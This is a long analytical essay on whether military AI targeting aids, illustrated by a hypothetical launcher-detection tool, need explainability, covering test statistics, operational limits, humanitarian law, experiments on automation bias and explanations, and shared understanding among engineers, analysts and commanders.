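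Durán and Jongsma think that having a justified belief is not enough to justify acting on it. Suppose an algorithm reliably detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both are putting safety first. Similarly, a commander with good reason to believe that a vehicle is a launcher still has to decide whether to attack it. A review of the medical debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds the case against autonomous black boxes compelling, but not the case against every medical AI that lacks explainability. This distinction is roughly the same as the one between a weapon that attacks by itself and the launcher aid.

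### Whether critics ask more of machines than of people

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that critics hold opaque AI to a standard people could not meet. People are often wrong about what moved them and make up reasons afterwards. Someone assessing a loan may be swayed in the first few seconds by the applicant's smart suit. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation of automated decisions, but doubt that the explanation should describe the system's inner workings. When people justify a choice, even after months of thought, they usually offer a few sentences about the factor that counted most. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of automated decisions should give the same level of detail.

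The double standard does seem to exist. Young (2022) reports on research by the psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people ask less of human decision-makers because they wrongly believe they understand how others decide. This mistake may explain why people hold the double standard, but the double standard could still be justified for other reasons.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, offers a better reason. Hill is willing to grant that AI can be as transparent as a person, but argues that their hidden processes differ. People's hidden processes evolved slowly and are much the same from one person to the next. AI systems change quickly and come from different data and instructions, so they may reach decisions that no person would. Hill's extreme case is a machine that turns the universe into paper clips, but the argument also covers new and better-hidden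 kinds of discrimination.

It applies to imagery too. An instructor who has trained fifty analysts knows roughly what the fifty-first will get wrong. Fifty image networks are a poorer guide to the next one, which may fail because of a speckle too faint for any analyst to see. However, what Hill's argument supports is a demand to know how a machine fails, and testing is one way to find out. (Hill also calls the hidden processes in people "safe", which is generous in a discussion of war.)

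Another reason to ask more of the aid is that every unit may be running the same copy. A blind spot in the aid would then affect every desk at once, and two analysts who both rely on it would not discover the problem by comparing flags. An analyst's blind spot affects only one desk, and a colleague may notice it. This difference justifies testing the aid more strictly than any one analyst, but it does not obviously justify demanding an explanation of each flag.

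### What a clean test proves

Suppose the launcher aid fails on each image with probability *p*. Its chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible, statisticians commonly set this chance at 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

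*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. After 300 clean trials it is about 1%. If the aid really failed on 1% of images or more, a run that clean would happen at most one time in 20. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 trials cannot show that. Even one failure makes the requirement noticeably stiffer:

| Claim about the failure rate | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
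|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | About 30 | About 47 |
| Below 1% | About 300 | About 470 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | About 4,700 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | About 47,000 |

The last row is reasonable. If a unit's drones send back 10,000 images a day, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 still means about one failure a day.

A team needs separate trials for each of the two ways the aid can fail. To show that it misses fewer than 1% of launchers, the team needs about 300 different launchers, and pictures of lorries don't count towards that number. If the team uses 300 video frames from flights over ten launchers, and the aid either recognises a given launcher in every frame or misses it in every frame, the team has run only ten trials, and the upper limit on the miss rate is about 26%.

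A test run without errors is also weak evidence if engineers adjust the aid after each failure and repeat the same images until it passes. To prevent this, the UK Ministry of Defence requires separate data for training, testing and verification, and reserves the verification data for a separate team. When developers update a system, the ministry also requires them to retest its old behaviour as well as test the new, since a network can lose one ability while gaining another.

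### Why war is unlike the test

All of these figures depend on the assumption that the test images are like a random sample of those the aid will process in use. This is nearly true for a machine that sorts post, but less so in war, where an enemy has some control over which images the aid receives.

The aid might miss only 1% of launchers in tests, all of them painted in one unusual camouflage pattern. If the enemy found out and painted every launcher that way, the unchanged aid would miss them all. Average accuracy on past images is a poor guide to accuracy on images chosen to defeat the aid. The ministry requires teams to analyse such threats, including misleading inputs and tampering with the training data, but this helps only with the tricks the teams think of.

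Terrain, weather and equipment change even without enemy action. A replacement camera may render heat slightly differently, so the ministry wants training data to come from sensors like those on the finished system. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) examines a hypothetical American targeting system that combines several sources of data. The system needs monitoring and retraining because its environment and missions change, and its non-deterministic behaviour complicates conventional testing. Retraining produces a new set of parameters, so 300 failure-free trials of the old version are at best indirect evidence about the new one.

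Testing can also miss rare cases, which are often the ones people care about most. If one vehicle in 10,000 is a bus full of evacuees under netting, a random sample of 300 vehicles has a 97% chance of containing none. An average can also hide a complete failure in one condition. If 1% of trials have snow, an aid that always fails in snow but works everywhere else will have an overall failure rate of only about 1%.

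Testers can include extra buses and extra snow, and the ministry suggests giving rare classes more than their natural share of the data. They then learn more about those cases, but the overall score no longer describes ordinary use. (How often a flag is right in the field also depends on how common launchers are there.)

### The operational design domain

The UK Ministry of Defence deals with changing conditions mainly by restricting where people may use a system. The launcher aid's operational design domain might be daylight, temperate farmland, one type of camera, and heights between 1,000 and 3,000 metres. The ministry requires measures that keep a system's behaviour within bounds, and these may limit the area, the time or the function. It does not expect a system to be free of errors inside its domain or reliable outside it.

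Testing has to cover the domain, its boundaries and "realistic edge cases". For the aid, that means dusk as well as noon, and flights at 2,900 and 3,100 metres. Teams must also show that the system behaves safely when it receives inputs from outside the domain, for example by flagging nothing in a night image instead of guessing. Once the system is in service, someone must monitor its performance and its surroundings. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, guidance for industry on the ministry's approach also describes assurance as a repeated cycle, which should include evidence about the whole system as well as the model.

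Test results are more believable when they cover a narrow domain, because 300 trials over farmland in daylight are good evidence about farmland in daylight. But a force that wants to use the aid widely needs many more trials. Four kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather and two seasons make 24 combinations, and at 300 trials each, supporting an error rate below 1% in all of them would take about 7,200 trials without an error.

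A harder problem is that people describe the domain in their own terms, such as "farmland" and "daylight", while the network may be responding to something else. The aid that had learned to recognise sandy heath could have passed every test in a domain described as "dry ground, clear weather, summer". The ministry acknowledges, in a passage on synthetic data, that AI may pick up on different features than a person would. To judge whether a trial resembles use, testers need to know which features affect the model's output, and they cannot learn this from the test score.

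Explanation methods are hardest to replace when testers are deciding which features to vary. Without the hints these methods give, testers have to guess, and a very large number of trials may all share the same flaw. Relying on performance is therefore harder to justify for a system that nobody has tried to explain than for one that engineers have probed and found hard to explain.

### "At least equivalent"

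It makes more sense to compare an AI system with the tired analyst who would otherwise do the work than to expect perfection. Where AI supports or replaces an existing method, the UK Ministry of Defence requires teams to consider whether the existing performance targets are still acceptable. If they are, the ministry says in paragraph 77 that it "may be appropriate" to show that the new system is "Globally At Least Equivalent". Elsewhere it gives the example of planning vehicle routes, where the risk of failure should be no greater than when people planned them. French railway engineers have a very similar rule for new transport systems.

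This standard treats people and machines alike, which Zerilli and colleagues would probably support. To apply it, the ministry has to know how good its analysts are, and that requires a separate large trial. Suppose that analysts and the aid each miss 5% of launchers. A team would need nearly 6,000 launcher images for the analysts and as many again for the aid to have an 80% chance of showing, at the usual level of confidence, that the aid's miss rate is no more than one percentage point higher. Testing both on the same images could reduce the number.

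"Globally" is ambiguous here. Suppose that analysts working alone miss ten launchers in a hundred and wrongly report two lorries in a thousand as launchers. With the aid, they miss four launchers but wrongly report five lorries. Whether the two results are equivalent overall depends on how many missed launchers are as bad as one wrongly reported lorry, and no test can settle that. The aid also shifts risk from the soldiers whom the launchers threaten to the lorry drivers.

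A unit can also make more mistakes with the aid than without it, even if the error rate is the same. If the aid lets the unit examine ten times as much footage, the same rate produces ten times as many wrong reports. A team that uses paragraph 77 would benefit from comparing the number of mistakes per month as well as the rate per image.

### What the law asks about a single target

Even a perfectly measured success rate describes the system as a whole, but some duties concern a single case, such as one vehicle on one road. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen illustrated this difference with a rodeo that a thousand people are watching but only 499 have paid to enter. The organiser sues one spectator and has no other evidence. It is more likely than not that this spectator did not pay, which is normally enough in a civil case, yet few people think the court should find against him. The figures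 would be the same if he had bought a ticket. Similarly, a system's flags can be correct nine times in ten even when the one the analyst is looking at is wrong.

Statistics can help to satisfy some duties in the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, but others require more than statistics. Article 36, which requires states to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances", is mostly of the first kind. Reviewers are judging a type of weapon, so results from many trials are the right sort of evidence, and a well-defined operational design domain shows which circumstances that evidence covers. Reviewers still need to find the circumstances in which the weapon would fail to tell soldiers from civilians, which a good average may hide.

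The principle of distinction requires attackers to direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Part of the principle concerns the weapon, since the protocol forbids weapons that attackers cannot direct at a specific military objective. But Article 50 concerns the individual in view, whom attackers must treat as a civilian if there is doubt about that person's status. Wood expects designers who act in good faith to respond to this rule by setting their systems cautiously, accepting more missed targets in exchange for fewer wrong ones. Cautious settings lower everyone's risk of being wrongly targeted, but they do not resolve doubt about whether a particular person is a civilian.

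The duty of precaution is more demanding. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. If nine flags in ten are correct, a commander who attacked on flags alone would expect one strike in ten to hit something else. That success rate does not excuse an analyst who has time to look at earlier footage of the vehicle from doing so. But if a launch seems minutes away and there is no other source, the flag may be the best information available. The protocol does not set a percentage, and much will depend on what else is on the road and what would happen if the commander waited.

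However, the law does not require an account of the aid's inner workings. Commanders act on radar returns and informers' reports without being able to say exactly how either came about. When it ratified the protocol, the UK declared that commanders have to decide on the information reasonably available to them at the time. They need some reason to think that this particular vehicle is a launcher. A faithful explanation of why the aid flagged it could provide one, but so could the vehicle's tracks, a second sensor, or an analyst's inspection of the tube. For a decision aid, then, the objection shows that test results cannot replace evidence about the individual vehicle, but it does not show that this evidence has to come from the network's inner workings.

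The problem is worse for an autonomous weapon, because nobody checks the target before the attack. The people responsible have to take precautions beforehand, by choosing a place, a time and a type of target that make the weapon unlikely to encounter anything it might wrongly attack. That may be feasible for a system that defends a ship on an empty sea. But people using a drone to hunt launchers over farmland would be relying almost entirely on its success rate, which is hardest to trust in that setting.

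### The Red Cross position and the dispute over predictability

In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross called on states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Its main concern was that such weapons would have indiscriminate effects. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended limits on the types of target and on the duration and area of use, much like the bounds in the ministry's directive.

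The committee's wording is about a weapon's effects, so it does not obviously require anyone to follow a network's calculations. "It attacks whatever emits this radar signal, inside this area, for one hour" explains those effects quite well. Yet the committee listed explaining separately from predicting, which suggests that a good record of predictions would not be enough. At the least, a commander should be able to say afterwards why the weapon struck what it did. If the weapon relies on an image network, the commander might be able to say only that the network gave the vehicle a high score.

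Some critics doubt that the people who use such weapons could predict their effects. Wood discusses a 2022 paper by Alexander Blanchard and Mariarosaria Taddeo, who argue that machine learning makes autonomous weapons inherently unpredictable as well as opaque. Weapons that keep learning in service are a particular worry, because their behaviour can drift from what the testers saw. Wood notes that Blanchard and Taddeo use a strict definition of autonomous weapons, which affects how widely their argument applies.

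Wood replies by distinguishing between predicting what a system will do in a given situation and predicting what it will do when the situation is unknown. Holland Michel, in the UN study of predictability, imagined a drone that maps a network of tunnels by itself. Nobody can predict exactly what it will do, because nobody knows what is in the tunnels. Wood accepts this but points out that the same is true of a soldier sent into the tunnels, and even of a simple machine with one fixed response to each input. In Wood's view, responsible use depends on the first kind of prediction.

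Conditional prediction answers the complaint that nobody can foresee everything a weapon will do, a complaint that would rule out soldiers too. It is less convincing for image networks, because a conditional prediction is only useful if people can describe the condition, and Wood concedes that the angle of approach, the temperature and the light may all affect what a system decides. "If it sees a lorry under netting, it will hold fire" may be true when the system approaches from the south but false from the north. Testing can usually provide a rate instead, such as one wrong attack per hundred lorries in daylight over farmland. Wood also sets aside systems that learn in service, the case where Blanchard and Taddeo's objection is strongest.

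For a frozen system with a narrow domain, a conditional rate may be enough to plan with, especially where few civilians are present. The commander also has to know that the condition still holds. If the weapon loses radio contact and then cloud comes in or it drifts over a town, the rate measured over farmland in daylight no longer applies, and nobody can call the weapon back.

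## Whether explanations help the people who use a system

Unlike a weapon out of radio contact, the launcher aid works with an analyst, who checks every flag and can reject it. An explanation beside the box might help the analyst decide which flags to reject. The claim that explanations help may mean that users feel they understand the system, or that they make better decisions with it. There is plenty of evidence that explanations make users feel they understand, but a defence ministry needs to know whether explanations improve decisions.

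### Feeling informed and deciding well

People decide well with an aid if they accept its correct outputs and reject its wrong ones. Researchers call this appropriate reliance. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a study of dermatologists, describes it as distinguishing correct from incorrect advice and acting accordingly.

Researchers have to measure both halves, because an explanation can improve one and damage the other. Suppose that 80 of 100 flags are launchers and 20 are lorries, and that analysts check them with and without explanations. With invented figures, the results might be:

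| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags accepted, out of 80 | 68 | 76 |
| Wrong flags rejected, out of 20 | 10 | 6 |
| Right decisions, out of 100 | 78 | 82 |
| Lorries reported as launchers | 10 | 14 |

An experiment that measured only right decisions would count these explanations as a success, although the unit now reports four more lorries as launchers.

The total number of right decisions can rise even if analysts get no better at telling launchers from lorries. If an aid is right nine times in ten, and something makes analysts 10 percentage points more likely to accept any flag, then out of every 100 flags they accept nine more correct ones and one more wrong one, a net gain of eight right decisions. An order to trust the aid more could have produced the same gain.

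Asking users whether an explanation helped is even less informative. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) recounts experiments by Mark Steyvers and colleagues in which 301 people judged answers from a language model. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were right.

Hood (2023), in *The Devil You Don't Know*, found a similar gap between what people reported and what they did. Hood, who works for the American agency that analyses satellite imagery, ran experiments for the US intelligence community's university. Experienced professionals said they relied more on an AI's advice when it was more explainable, but their reliance did not increase. They were more accurate with the more explainable advice, though, so explanations can help even when users misjudge how. The professionals were also more accurate, and disliked the AI less, when they could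 choose how much explanation to see, whichever level they chose. A display that lets the analyst open or close the explanation would be an easy way to try this.

### Wood's argument about users

Wood thinks explanations mainly help engineers and investigators, and bases this view on how weapons operate in the field. If a weapon has no human overseer, nobody can read an explanation during the mission. Reading explanations beforehand would help little, because nobody knows the exact conditions in which the weapon will meet each object. A list covering all the possible conditions would be too long to use, and a shortened list would leave some out.

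Wood points out that someone who does supervise a system may have little time to read. An explanation short enough to read in combat will probably omit some of the subtle factors behind the decision, possibly including the one that caused a mistake. A longer explanation might reveal the fault, but the user may have no time to read it or may need an engineer's training to follow it. A user who has seen the system do well many times may also come to treat its explanations as justifications and stop checking them.

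Wood's main worry is that armed forces will cut training because explanations make systems seem easier to use than they are. Commanders might assume that someone trained on one system can switch to a similar one, since both provide explanations, or that any attentive person can operate either. Explainability could then become a formality before deployment. Wood gives no example of a force that has cut training for this reason, but it is plausible because training is expensive.

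Wood recommends close teams of people and machines instead of explanations, on the model of dog handlers and their dogs. Wood's dog, Buddy, for example, sniffs in at least six ways. One means that there might be food nearby. Another means that Buddy knows there is food and is trying to reach it first, so the lead has to go on at once. Wood could describe this second kind as faster and more frantic, but a stranger would have nothing to compare it with. An animal psychologist might be better than a dog's handler at explaining its behaviour but worse at predicting it.

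Some evidence supports Wood here. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites earlier research in which teams performed better once people had an accurate picture of an AI's strengths and weaknesses, even though the AI was no more accurate. An analyst can build such a picture from experience, without knowing why the weaknesses exist.

### Where the comparison with dogs is weak

A supplier can replace the launcher aid's model overnight, whereas a handler may work with the same dog for years. In 2019 Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed that an update that makes an AI more accurate can make the team less accurate, because the new version makes mistakes where users had learned to trust the old one. An analyst who knows to be careful with flags over timber yards may not know that the new version makes mistakes around cranes. Knowing what the new version responds to could help analysts adjust faster, although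 they might learn this from a warning from the engineers rather than from the aid's explanation of each flag.

Handlers also get quick feedback. Wood finds out within seconds whether there was food in the grass, while an analyst who reports a launcher may never hear what it turned out to be. Analysts who use an aid for months without feedback become familiar with it, but they may not get good at predicting its mistakes. Wood's proposal would work much better in a unit that tells its analysts whether their reports were correct.

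The best reply to Wood is that an explanation can help the analyst spot a mistake in a single output. Analysts learn from experience where the aid tends to go wrong, but it can also make mistakes where it usually does well. Suppose that it flags a vehicle on a clear road at noon, and a heat map is brightest on the shadow of a nearby pylon. That patch of colour may be the only sign on the screen that something is wrong with this flag. The map has to be faithful, and the analyst needs time to look at it and enough knowledge to find it odd. Wood would probably add that an experienced handler is most likely to notice, and does allow that explanations might supplement a good team. It is still disputed whether people who see explanations catch more mistakes.

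### Experiments with military personnel

The largest of the recent military experiments is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky. They built a close replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). The personnel showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine even when it deserves trust, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Many writers expect the opposite, automation bias, in which soldiers approve whatever the machine recommends.

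In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026), participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. More detailed information removed the difference. According to the abstract, explainable features also led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of the recommendations.

This study is good evidence that explanations change how much soldiers trust a targeting aid. It is weaker evidence that explanations improve decisions, because soldiers may be willing to approve a strike that they should reject. Trusting the system and the officers equally would be a mistake if the system were less accurate. Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

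Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, did measure whether people's decisions were right, but did not test explanations. They asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. Each cadet had ten attempts, with seven or ten seconds for each. After most attempts, the cadet was shown an opinion attributed to a human analyst or an AI, which was right or wrong at random, and could then change the answer. The comparison group was 702 members of the public of similar age and education.

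In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice by eye, cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These are percentages of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for practice scores and knowledge of AI.

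They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. That conclusion looks doubtful. They say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their total of 516 for the cadets is almost exactly the number of easy rounds with AI advice of any kind. The 45% may therefore include many trials in which the participant's first answer was right, the AI agreed with it, and the participant kept it.

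In the same study, cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when they were told the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when they were told it was still being tested. This made little difference to the public (11.7% and 11.4%). So a sentence about testing, without any explanation of how the system worked, was enough to make the cadets adjust their trust in a sensible direction.

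The 702 people came from an earlier study by Horowitz and Kahn, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to it, people with a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those with the most. If the background itself causes this pattern, a half-day introduction to AI could make analysts more prone to automation bias. But the study compared different people at one time, so it cannot show what a course would do.

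In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe the experiment closest to the launcher aid. In 2024 they showed each of 81 Australian officer cadets a dozen short video clips, filmed as if from a remotely operated gun. A stranger came into view holding, for example, a rifle or a camera, and the cadet decided whether to shoot. Some clips had boxes and labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of these were wrong. The other clips had no boxes or labels.

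The labels had no statistically significant effect, whether they were right or wrong. In one of the two scenarios, cadets did much worse when the stranger held a camera, shooting people who posed no threat, and a correct label did not measurably prevent this. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets trusted their own eyes, partly because the instructions had warned them that labels could be wrong. With only 81 participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect. It also tested only the system's output, the label, so it cannot show what effect an explanation of the label would have had.

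Researchers have paid less attention to intelligence analysts. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) gave half of 30 participants an AI tool for analysing 50 media articles and compared them with the half who had no tool. This design can measure the value of the tool, but not the value of explaining what it does.

### Experiments that vary the explanation

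Researchers have tested explanations mostly on civilians doing civilian tasks. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that plain-language explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference chance could easily explain, so the study gives no sign that explanations helped anyone catch the AI's mistakes. The paper warns against reading the result that way. People overrode wrong advice measurably less often when the advice was split by type of input, as if the launcher aid gave separate verdicts for its thermal and ordinary cameras.

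Other recent results are less favourable. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model made people rely on its predictions more, but much of the increase was in reliance on wrong predictions, and overall accuracy barely changed. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested educational tutoring decisions with an AI that was right 80% of the time. Written reasoning made people less likely to reject the AI's suggestions, whether they were right or wrong. In most conditions, people with the AI were less accurate than the AI alone.

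Older experiments found much the same. In 2021 Bansal and colleagues had about 1,600 online workers judge the tone of reviews or answer law-school admission questions, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

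Also in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested a model that needed no separate explanation, so their results cannot be blamed on an unfaithful one. Across several experiments with 3,800 participants, people estimated the prices of New York flats using a simple formula. Some could see the formula and others saw only its answer. Those who saw a short formula were better at predicting its answers, but no better at judging when to follow it. They were also worse at correcting its large mistakes about unusual flats, apparently because they had too much information to deal with. These results suggest that a readable model does not by itself make its users vigilant.

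Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks like the analyst's. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference. Combining the two tended to improve results when people were already better than the AI at the task.

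A more favourable meta-analysis, by Sargent and colleagues, appears in *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*. Across 89 experiments, making a system more transparent improved speed, error rates and people's awareness of the situation. It may also have made them rely too much on the system when it was wrong. The two meta-analyses may both be right, because transparency covers more than giving reasons for outputs.

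Explanations can sometimes help people notice mistakes. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* cites research in which they improved people's judgement by showing where the model's reasoning differed from their own. In the example of the pylon's shadow, the analyst expects the model to have relied on the tube, sees that it relied on the shadow, and so has a reason to check the image again. A fluent paragraph about why the vehicle resembles a launcher doesn't show the analyst any such difference, and a system can produce that kind of paragraph just as easily when the vehicle is a lorry.

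### What carries over to an operator under stress

Explanations tend to make people accept more outputs, both good and bad. This probably applies to military users too, because it has appeared in tasks as different as book reviews and tutoring. Stress may well strengthen the tendency. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes overreliance as often a rational trade-off between the effort of checking and its benefit, and that effort is harder to spare when time is short. Shereshevsky illustrates how AI speeds up targeting by comparing a human-led process that finds a hundred targets in a year with an AI system that generates fifty in a day. However, *AI Knows Best?* describes time pressure as an open question, and its participants took longer with AI help than without it.

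The effects are unlikely to be the same size among military professionals. An online worker pricing flats has little at stake and no training in the task, while a professional may be more sceptical, as the Israeli and Australian results suggest. But those results don't show that soldiers are immune to automation bias, because nobody in the experiments was in danger or at the end of a twelve-hour shift. The West Point cadets also received wrong advice about half the time, which would make most people wary. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate, so soldiers may be least likely to question an aid that has been reliable.

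None of these military experiments measured errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alert. An analyst who relies on the boxes may stop searching the rest of the picture. Explanations of flags cannot help with this, because the aid produces no flag for a launcher it misses.

In the best-known real case, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. Accounts of the cause differ. Wood cites one that blames overconfidence in the ship's Aegis combat system and a poor interface, while Kahn and colleagues cite the incident as an example of algorithm aversion, saying the crew rejected a correct identification. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's data showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported that it was descending. A display that made the climb obvious might have corrected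 this error, but an explanation of how Aegis worked would hardly have done so.

### Ways to disagree with the machine

At a meeting in December 2025, the UK Ministry of Defence's ethics panel asked for ways to disagree with the machine because its members worried that AI could give people fewer opportunities to influence a system's output. Alexander Blanchard, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, pointed out at the meeting that false information from a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. Blanchard concluded that efforts to reduce the risk must focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard wrong outputs.

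This gives a ministry two places to stop a mistake. An analyst may believe a false flag, but a commander who waits for a second source will not act on it. But Blanchard's point applies best to false alarms. If the aid misses a real launcher, soldiers may die because nobody acted, without anyone having to accept a particular statement. Other participants noted that systems used earlier in the process can have an "invisible" influence on later decisions. For example, an analyst who can reject a flag has little chance to object when an earlier system sends the drone to another valley.

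People can disagree with a system more easily when it gives them a specific reason to examine. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* asks what a soldier should make of a "59% chance of attack", and argues that infantry may not need to know how an AI reached an answer but do need to know how to use it. An explanation such as "long tube on the truck bed" is easier to dispute than a bare score, because the analyst can look at the truck bed. Even an imperfect explanation may be useful in this way, provided the analyst treats it as a claim to check.

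*Human-AI Complementarity* reports that people over-rely less on AI advice if they decide for themselves before seeing it. The West Point cadets decided first, which may be one reason so few followed wrong advice. The launcher aid shows its box before the analyst has judged the image. Making analysts search every image unaided would remove most of the aid's value, but they could do so for a sample. For the rest, the display could first show candidate vehicles without scores, mixed with a few that the aid had not flagged, and show the aid's result only after the analyst had judged each candidate.

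A "reject" button is of little use if pressing it means filling in a form while "accept" takes one click, or if a superior asks only about the rejections. A low rejection rate is also hard to interpret, because it could mean the aid is very good or that nobody is checking. In training, a unit could find out which by adding pictures of known lorries, marked as launchers, to the queue and counting how many the analysts catch. Running the same exercise with and without explanations would show whether the explanations help those analysts.

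## Shared understanding among engineers, operators and commanders

The commander who receives an analyst's report still has to know how reliable it is, however carefully the analyst has checked the launcher aid's flags. Neither of them built or tested the aid, so both rely on what its engineers have told them. The UK Ministry of Defence calls what such people need "context-specific shared understanding". The phrase is from the full text of the Understanding principle, which AI Knowledge Tree's *What does Understanding mean in the context of AI development* reproduces. The ministry does not define the phrase and uses it about suppliers, allied forces and civilians, but a unit needs shared understanding among its own people first.

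### What "shared" can mean

Two people who share a secret know the same thing. People can't share an understanding of the launcher aid in that way, because an analyst has no use for the training code and a commander has no time to learn it. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts in JSP 936 that "not everyone will need to know every aspect" of a system. But if each person knew only his or her own job, nothing would be shared at all. A workable definition lies in between. People share an understanding of a system if:

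- each of them knows what his or her role requires about it
- their beliefs about it, and about who checks what, do not conflict
- each of them knows whom to ask about the rest

Agreement about the aid is worth little without knowledge of it, since a whole unit can agree that it works at dusk and be wrong. People also need to know what checks their colleagues make. Suppose the analyst passes on a flag quickly, trusting the commander to wait for a second source, while the commander assumes the analyst has already found one. Neither is mistaken about the aid, but a strike could then depend on a single flag.

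Small differences in what people believe about the aid do no harm. If an engineer thinks it finds 95% of launchers and an analyst thinks it finds 93%, they will probably make the same decisions. A difference matters if it would make them act at cross purposes, for example if one treated a flag as a lead and the other treated it as an identification.

Psychologists have studied this problem in teams since about 1990 under the name "shared mental models". A mental model is a person's working picture of how something behaves. In 2001 Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas pointed out that their colleagues variously used "shared" to mean overlapping, identical, compatible, or distributed across the team. The definition above mostly combines "compatible" and "distributed", with a small overlap. Knowing whom to ask is close to what Daniel Wegner called transactive memory, in which members of a group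 remember who knows what instead of all learning everything.

Some evidence suggests that shared understanding helps teams. In 2000 John Mathieu and colleagues had 56 pairs of students fly missions in a computer combat simulator, and pairs with more similar mental models worked together better and performed better. Beng-Chong Lim and Katherine Klein studied 71 military teams in Singapore in 2006. Teams performed better when their members' mental models were similar, and also when those models were accurate. Both results are correlations, so good teamwork may also produce similar mental models. The teams were also not relying on machine learning, which can fail in ways nobody on the team has seen before.

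The ministry counts the people who support, train and maintain an AI system as part of the team using it, along with the operator. Many of them will never meet the commander, so they and the commander can't correct each other's mistaken beliefs in conversation, as two students in a simulator can.

### What each role has to know

The AI Knowledge Tree is a set of online teaching cards, made with the ministry's science laboratory to start discussion in project teams. According to AI Knowledge Tree's *How much understanding is sufficient*, appropriate understanding means the minimum knowledge that each group needs for safe and ethical work with a system. The card covers developers, operators, supervisors and decision-makers in general terms. Applied to the launcher aid, with a legal adviser added, it might come to this:

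| Role | Purpose | Limits | Failures | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | The exact task, and which images the training used | The tested conditions, and how performance changes near their edges | Known errors, their likely causes, and how an enemy could provoke them | Which weaknesses the owner of the risk has to hear about |
| Operator (the analyst) | The aid suggests where to look and does not confirm a target | When to stop using it, in terms visible on the job | Timber lorries that get a box, and launchers that get none | How often a flag is right over this ground |
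| Supervisor | How the aid fits into the work of the shift | Whether today's conditions are still inside them | Whether errors are rising, or analysts have stopped checking | When to report a problem, and to whom |
| Commander | Which decisions a report based on the aid can support | Where the force cannot count on it | How many reports are wrong, and how many launchers the unit still misses | Who could be harmed by each kind of mistake |
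| Legal adviser | Which uses the legal review covered | Which conditions the review assumed | Mistakes that endanger civilians | What further checks are feasible before an attack |

The card is most specific about developers, who need full technical documentation, including the model's architecture and the origin of its data. Operators need practical knowledge of how the system behaves, how it fails and where its limits are. For decision-makers above the operators, the card lists a "broader understanding" of capabilities, ethics and risk management, and awareness of strategic risks and governance. This is too general for a commander deciding whether to act on a report, who needs to know at least how often such reports are right in that place.

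A second card, AI Knowledge Tree's *AI-Driven Command Decisions and Battlefield Recommendations*, describes an imagined system that recommends tactical decisions. In the worst case, a hurried commander approves a strike based on flawed data about civilian movements, and many civilians die without any military gain. The proposed remedy is a system that flags weak data, quantifies the risks and offers other courses of action. The developer is responsible for accuracy and the organisation for training, but the commander remains ultimately accountable.

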